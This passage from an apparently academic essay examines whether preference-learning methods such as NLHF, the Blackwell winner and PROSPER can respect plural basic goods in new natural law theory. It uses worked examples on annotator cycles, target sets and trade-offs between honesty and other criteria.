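Some of these cycles are unrelated to the content of the responses. In the Quora comparisons, models that strongly favoured options in a particular position were more likely to produce cycles. When those models were excluded, leaving 14 models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. A second measure, which uses only the order of the models, weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. If better judges produce fewer cycles, an NLHF policy trained on their preferences would be less likely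 to mix its responses, however many goods the choice involved.

Other cycles may have a more meaningful source. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model can answer from different preference orderings on different occasions. Each ordering is transitive, but pooling the answers can produce a cycle, as pooling several people's votes can. The researchers recover the separate orderings by fitting a statistical model that allows for more than one.

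Comparable rates for human annotators are harder to find. An annotator who sees each request once, with two responses, never makes the three comparisons that would reveal a cycle. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but this shows only that they exist. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experiments on choice under uncertainty in which people's choices violated both transitivity and completeness, the assumption that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. The violation of completeness matters most to the comparison claim. According to the same study, most theories relax only one of the two assumptions. NLHF likewise allows cycles but still requires a number for every pair.

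### Plural goods or divided annotators

A mixed equilibrium can arise even among responses that serve the same basic good. Suppose three responses all recommend the language class, one briefly, one in detail and one in a friendly tone. Annotators who disagree about length and tone can easily produce a cycle, and the policy will then randomize among three ways of recommending the same class. Since a language model can word any piece of advice in thousands of ways, many cycles in a large set of responses may be of this kind.

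Nor do different basic goods guarantee a mixture, since a Condorcet winner excludes the other options whatever goods they offer.

An annotator who finds all three evenings incomparable and picks at random in each comparison will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Across many such annotators, the random choices cancel out and every win rate approaches one half, so the equilibrium depends on whatever small imbalance is left. The cycles that remain in a large sample come from consistent differences between annotators, or from consistent biases such as a preference for the first response.

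Annotators also cannot ask for a mixture of responses. One might think that an adviser should not steer every lonely user towards choirs, even if a choir is a fine suggestion for each user. Flanigan and Si call such a priority inseparable, because what it recommends in one case depends on what the system does in others. They prove that comparisons of single responses can leave no trace of the most strongly inseparable priorities in the data. Variety in an NLHF policy's advice therefore does not show that annotators wanted it.

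The best argument for a connection between mixing and plural goods is that disagreement may be evidence of incomparability. If reason leaves the choice between the visit and the class open, careful people with different commitments will choose differently. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* discusses a related model from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person facing such a choice to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings. A panel of thoughtful annotators might serve as such a jury.

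The essay's own proposal shows why NLHF makes poor use of this evidence. The proposed system would have several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. It would form a preference only when all of them agree, and otherwise treat the choice as hard. A 70% to 30% split between reasonable rankings would therefore leave the choice open, just as an even split would. The unpenalized equilibrium follows the 70% majority, whether or not the minority's ranking is also reasonable.

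Unanimity would be too strict a rule for real annotators, because some are careless. When 95% of annotators recommend the hospital to a user with a life-threatening illness, disagreement from the other 5% does not make the choice hard. A developer would have to decide which disagreements to respect and which to dismiss as mistakes, but the comparisons do not record the reasons needed to tell them apart.

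## Whether comparing each good separately removes the objection

Developers could ask annotators about each good separately, such as which evening offers more friendship and which offers more knowledge, instead of asking which response they prefer overall. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) develops a game-theoretic method for such comparisons. The method comes closer than NLHF to meeting the natural law objection because annotators don't have to combine the goods into one overall preference.

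### The Blackwell winner

Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with two policies, one optimized for comfort and the other for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, so unpenalized NLHF would always choose it. NLHF also assumes that a mixture's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates, so no mixture of the two policies can be better than both. Yet in the example most people prefer a car that uses each policy half the time, because the comfortable policy does badly on speed and the fast one does badly on comfort, while the mixture is acceptable on both. Overall comparisons of the two original policies could not reveal that people would prefer the mixture.

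The method has five steps:

1. People compare each pair of options on each criterion. Every pair then has a list of win rates, one for each criterion, called a score vector.
2. Averaging within each criterion gives the score vector of one policy against another.
3. The designer chooses a target set, which contains all the score vectors she would accept. If she accepts one vector, she must also accept any vector that is at least as high on every criterion.
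4. For each policy, an algorithm finds the rival that pushes its score vector furthest from the target set.
5. The algorithm selects the policy for which this worst-case distance is smallest.

Writing S for the target set, the selected policy is

π* = the policy π that minimizes, over all policies, the maximum over rivals π′ of the distance from P(π beats π′) to S

where P now stands for the whole score vector. The researchers call this policy the Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied games with several payoffs at once. The designer can choose how to measure distance. In their study, the distance to a target set made only of minimums is the largest shortfall on any criterion.

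They give two example target sets for the car. The first requires a score of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. The second requires more than 30% on each and a combined score of at least 90%. A policy that scores 35% on comfort fails the first but meets the second if it scores at least 55% on speed.

With a single criterion and a target of at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the equilibrium of NLHF without its penalty. A target set can reproduce any weighted sum by accepting every score vector whose weighted average is at least one half. But some Blackwell winners are policies that no choice of weights would single out, so the method permits weighing goods but doesn't always require it.

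### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched animations of a simulated car under five driving policies, labelled A to E. Policy C avoided collisions, for example, while E kept to the centre lane and moved ahead of other cars when it could. Fifty people compared every pair of policies on five criteria: less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. They also said which car they would choose for a journey. C won these overall comparisons. The researchers also tried nine weighted sums of the criteria, and C won under all of them.

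The researchers fixed two target sets before collecting any data. One contained only minimums, ranging from 20% for quickness to 40% for collision risk. The other required at least 25% on every criterion and a combined score of at least 90% for low aggression and low collision risk. Each set produced a Blackwell winner that switched between policies, choosing again every 18 time steps. Forty-one people then compared these winners with the original policies.

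| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target set | Minimums only | Minimums and a combined score |
| Main ingredients | 31% E, 30% C, the rest A, B and D | 65% E, 31% C |
| Preferred to C overall | 29% | 66% |
| Preferred to E overall | 39% | 51% |

The p-value for R2's win over C was 0.0298, so a result at least this favourable would occur about 3% of the time if people had no preference between the two. But the researchers' hypothesis would have been supported if either of the two winners beat C. The usual correction for having two chances lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result is narrowly above that.

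The first group's comparisons also show how little the minimums-only set required. According to those figures, R1, R2 and always using policy E all met every minimum. The method therefore gave no basis for choosing R1 over R2, though the second group clearly judged them differently against C. R2 came from the target set that allowed a good score on aggression to make up for a worse one on collision risk.

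R2 did better than the method predicts. If scores average within each criterion, as the method assumes, the first group's answers imply that R2 should beat C about 45% of the time on low aggression and 44% on conservatism. The second group preferred R2 on those criteria 66% and 71% of the time. The two groups may have differed. Or people may judge a mixture of driving styles differently from its parts even on one criterion, which would undermine the averaging assumption.

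The study also differs from giving advice because a passenger gets several driving styles in a single journey, while a user who asks once how to spend her evening gets one recommendation.

### Two goods and two options

Suppose every annotator thinks the language class offers more knowledge and the visit to the neighbour offers more friendship. The target is at least one half on both goods. Bhatia and colleagues use this pattern of preferences in two of their proofs. Consider a policy that recommends the class with probability p:

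| Rival | Score on knowledge | Score on friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Always class | p/2 | 1 − p/2 |
| Always visit | 1/2 + p/2 | 1/2 − p/2 |

Against the first rival, the policy falls short of the target on knowledge by (1 − p)/2. Against the second, it falls short on friendship by p/2. The larger shortfall is smallest when p is one half, so the Blackwell winner recommends each option half the time. It still misses the target by 0.25, but always recommending the same option would miss it by 0.5.

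With a weighted sum, by contrast, if knowledge has weight w and friendship has weight 1 − w, the class beats the visit with probability w. The equilibrium is to always recommend the class when w is above one half, and to always recommend the visit when w is below it. At exactly one half, every mixture is an equilibrium, so no choice of weights makes the even mixture the only equilibrium.

The Blackwell winner also does well on the small-improvement test. Suppose free books make the class better for knowledge in 90% of comparisons with the plain class, and make no difference to friendship. The winner then recommends the class with books half the time, the visit half the time and the plain class never. The improved class replaces the plain one without reducing how often the visit is recommended. NLHF achieves a similar result only if annotators split exactly evenly between the visit and each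 version of the class.

Nor does the result jump when opinions about the two options change slightly. Suppose the class wins on knowledge with probability 1/2 + α, and the visit wins on friendship with probability 1/2 + β. The worst shortfalls are α(1 − p) and βp, which are equal when

p = α/(α + β)

If 90% of annotators think the class offers more knowledge but only 60% think the visit offers more friendship, the class gets 80% of the recommendations. Raising the 60% to 61% reduces the class's share to about 78%. The share changes much more gradually than under unpenalized NLHF, but the size of each majority now acts as a weight. The class gets the larger share because annotators agree more about which evening offers knowledge. That agreement does not show that knowledge is the greater good.

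The difficulty is more serious if the user has a third option, which is to go to the class one week and see the neighbour the next. Suppose everyone agrees that alternating offers less knowledge than attending the class every week, and less friendship than visiting the neighbour every week. A policy that always recommends alternating scores zero on knowledge against a policy that always recommends the class, so it misses the target by 0.5. The Blackwell winner never recommends alternating, even though it is the only option that provides both goods.

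This happens because the comparisons record which option offers more of a good but not how much more. If alternating instead won 30% of comparisons with the class on knowledge, and 30% with the visit on friendship, the winner would recommend only alternating. The recommendation changes at 25%, so a small shift in opinion can change the advice completely. Bhatia and colleagues prove a more limited stability. When the algorithm uses estimated win rates, the worst-case distance of the policy it selects exceeds the best possible by at most twice the largest error in those rates, though the policy itself may be very different.

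### Where weighing returns

The even split in the two-option example depends on treating a shortfall in knowledge as exactly as bad as an equal shortfall in friendship. The designer could weight them differently. If she multiplies shortfalls in knowledge by w1 and shortfalls in friendship by w2, the best policy balances

w1(1 − p)/2 = w2p/2

so the class's share becomes

p = w1/(w1 + w2)

If the designer weights knowledge over friendship by 3 to 1, the class gets 75% of the recommendations. Knowledge then falls short by at most 0.125 and friendship by at most 0.375, and the choice of weights treats these shortfalls as equally bad. Equal weights also set an exchange rate between the goods, so leaving the weights out of the formula does not make the method neutral.

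The designer can avoid the exchange rate by choosing a target that some policy can reach. Suppose she requires only 20% on each good. Any policy that recommends the class between 40% and 60% of the time meets both minimums, so its distance from the target is zero however she weights the shortfalls.

In this example, a policy can meet both minimums only if they add up to 50% or less. A designer who sets them at 35% for knowledge and 15% for friendship leaves only one acceptable policy, which recommends the class 70% of the time. Weights of 7 to 3 with the original target would give the same policy. Minimums therefore avoid fixing a rate of exchange only if more than one policy can meet them.

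A target set with a sloping edge sets an exchange rate between goods, even when a policy can reach the set. In the car example, the requirement that comfort and speed add up to 90% lets one percentage point of speed replace one of comfort, as long as both stay above 30%. The designer has to decide that these points are worth the same.

A target made only of reachable minimums is more like a commitment, such as the speed limit in Finnis's example. A designer could decide that neither friendship nor knowledge should disappear from the model's advice, without claiming to measure one against the other. This interpretation seems compatible with new natural law theory, though applying the theory to target sets is an inference. If the designer said that 20% was the correct amount of friendship, she would be making a claim about value that the theory rejects.

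The theory would not require such minimums in each person's life, because it allows commitments that leave less time for other goods. A translator who spends every free evening on languages may be acting reasonably. Minimums make more sense for a model that advises many people with different commitments, provided it adapts its answers to the commitments each user describes.

A minimum win rate also does not guarantee any amount of a good, because win rates only compare the available responses. If none of the responses offered any friendship, annotators might split evenly between them, and every policy would meet the minimum.

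### Later methods with several criteria

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Blackwell winner to language models. It sets the same minimum on every criterion, at one half or higher. Since no policy can guarantee more than one half, the exact minimum makes no difference, and the method amounts to maximizing the policy's worst score on any criterion against any rival. In the example of the class and the visit, it would again produce an even mixture.

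Ordinary self-play is not enough to find this policy. In NLHF it makes no difference whether the policy or its rival is chosen first, but with several criteria the order matters. A policy chosen after its rival could recommend the class equally often and score 50% on both goods, but one chosen first can guarantee at most 25% on each.

Zhang and colleagues also worried that a rival free to choose any policy could make every model look bad, so they penalize the rival for moving away from the reference policy. The rival's best reply then has an explicit formula, and engineers don't need to train a second model. For each prompt, their algorithm, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the model does worst and trains the model to improve on it.

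They tested PROSPER on models with three and seven billion parameters. A larger language model had written a checklist for each prompt, and another language model compared responses on each item. The next table gives benchmark scores for the larger of the two trained models, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

| Training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 37.1 |
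| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| PROSPER with one overall judgment | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| PROSPER with separate items | 49.2 | 55.4 |

Judging the checklist items separately helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. It also reduced preference cycles without eliminating them. Both versions of PROSPER did better than the weighted sum. No human annotators took part in these comparisons, and the checklists concerned the quality of responses to particular prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about friendship or knowledge.

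The judge also used a five-point scale, so the scores reflect how strongly it favoured a response on each item. This could help with an option such as alternating, which offers somewhat less of each good than the best alternative. But it assumes that the judge can measure how much more of a good one response offers than another, and that a given step on the scale means the same for every item.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, maximizing the win rate on a primary criterion while requiring minimum win rates on the others. The method measures every win rate against a fixed comparison policy, so it does not seek an equilibrium. Suppose knowledge is the primary criterion, friendship requires a win rate of at least 40%, and the comparison policy recommends the class and the visit equally often. Without the penalty for departing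 from the reference policy, the trained model would recommend the class 70% of the time, the most that the friendship minimum allows.

The exchange rate reappears in the solution, which favours each response according to

primary win rate + λ × secondary win rate

The algorithm raises λ when the model falls below the minimum and lowers it when the model exceeds the minimum. The designer therefore chooses λ indirectly, by setting the minimum. She also has to decide which good to maximize, and a new natural law theorist would ask why it should be knowledge rather than friendship.

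### Reasons and forbidden acts

Asking annotators about each good separately brings the data closer to the reasons claim. An annotator who says that the visit offers more friendship has identified something that makes it worth choosing. If she liked the advice only because it opened with a compliment, the question at least directs her attention to friendship instead. Developers still can't be sure she answered the question they asked, since people may give a response they like higher ratings on every criterion.

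Questions about basic goods are also harder than questions about cars, because participants could see which car reached its destination first. Finnis and Moschella deny that even two instances of the same good always have a common measure, so "Which offers more knowledge, Spanish or art history?" may have no answer. Forcing participants to choose would then make them compare two kinds of knowledge without a common measure, which is the same problem the method was supposed to remove by not comparing knowledge with friendship.

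The norms claim is even harder to meet. Suppose the designer adds honesty as a third criterion. All annotators judge a false story about the neighbour less honest than any honest response, and they split evenly when comparing two honest responses. A model that lies with probability q scores (1 − q)/2 on honesty against an honest rival. If the minimum score is 40%, the model can lie in one answer out of five and still meet it.

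Raising the minimum to 50% rules out the lie only if some policy can meet all the minimums. If knowledge and friendship also have minimums of 50%, every policy falls at least 25 percentage points short on one of them. The distance depends only on the largest shortfall, so a policy can also fall 25 points short on honesty without increasing the distance. If 60% of annotators think the false story does more for friendship than an honest suggestion to visit, the Blackwell winner recommends the class half the time and tells the lie the other half.

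Bao and colleagues criticize weighted sums because a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. They recommend hard constraints, or an order of priority in which lower objectives matter only once higher ones are satisfied. The Blackwell winner that lies has the problem they describe, although it does not use a weighted sum.

*Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) studies games in which each player ranks its objectives and never sacrifices a higher one for a lower one. A self-driving car, for example, would arrive late rather than speed, but would speed to avoid a collision. The designer specifies the objectives and their order in advance, so the method does not learn them from comparisons.

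Ranking friendship above knowledge in this way would contradict the comparison claim, though a defender of the classical hierarchy might accept it. Ranking honesty above both is easier to reconcile with new natural law theory, which absolutely forbids lying. But *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving at all, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. The new natural law norm against killing avoids this problem because it concerns intention, which a collision-risk score does not record.
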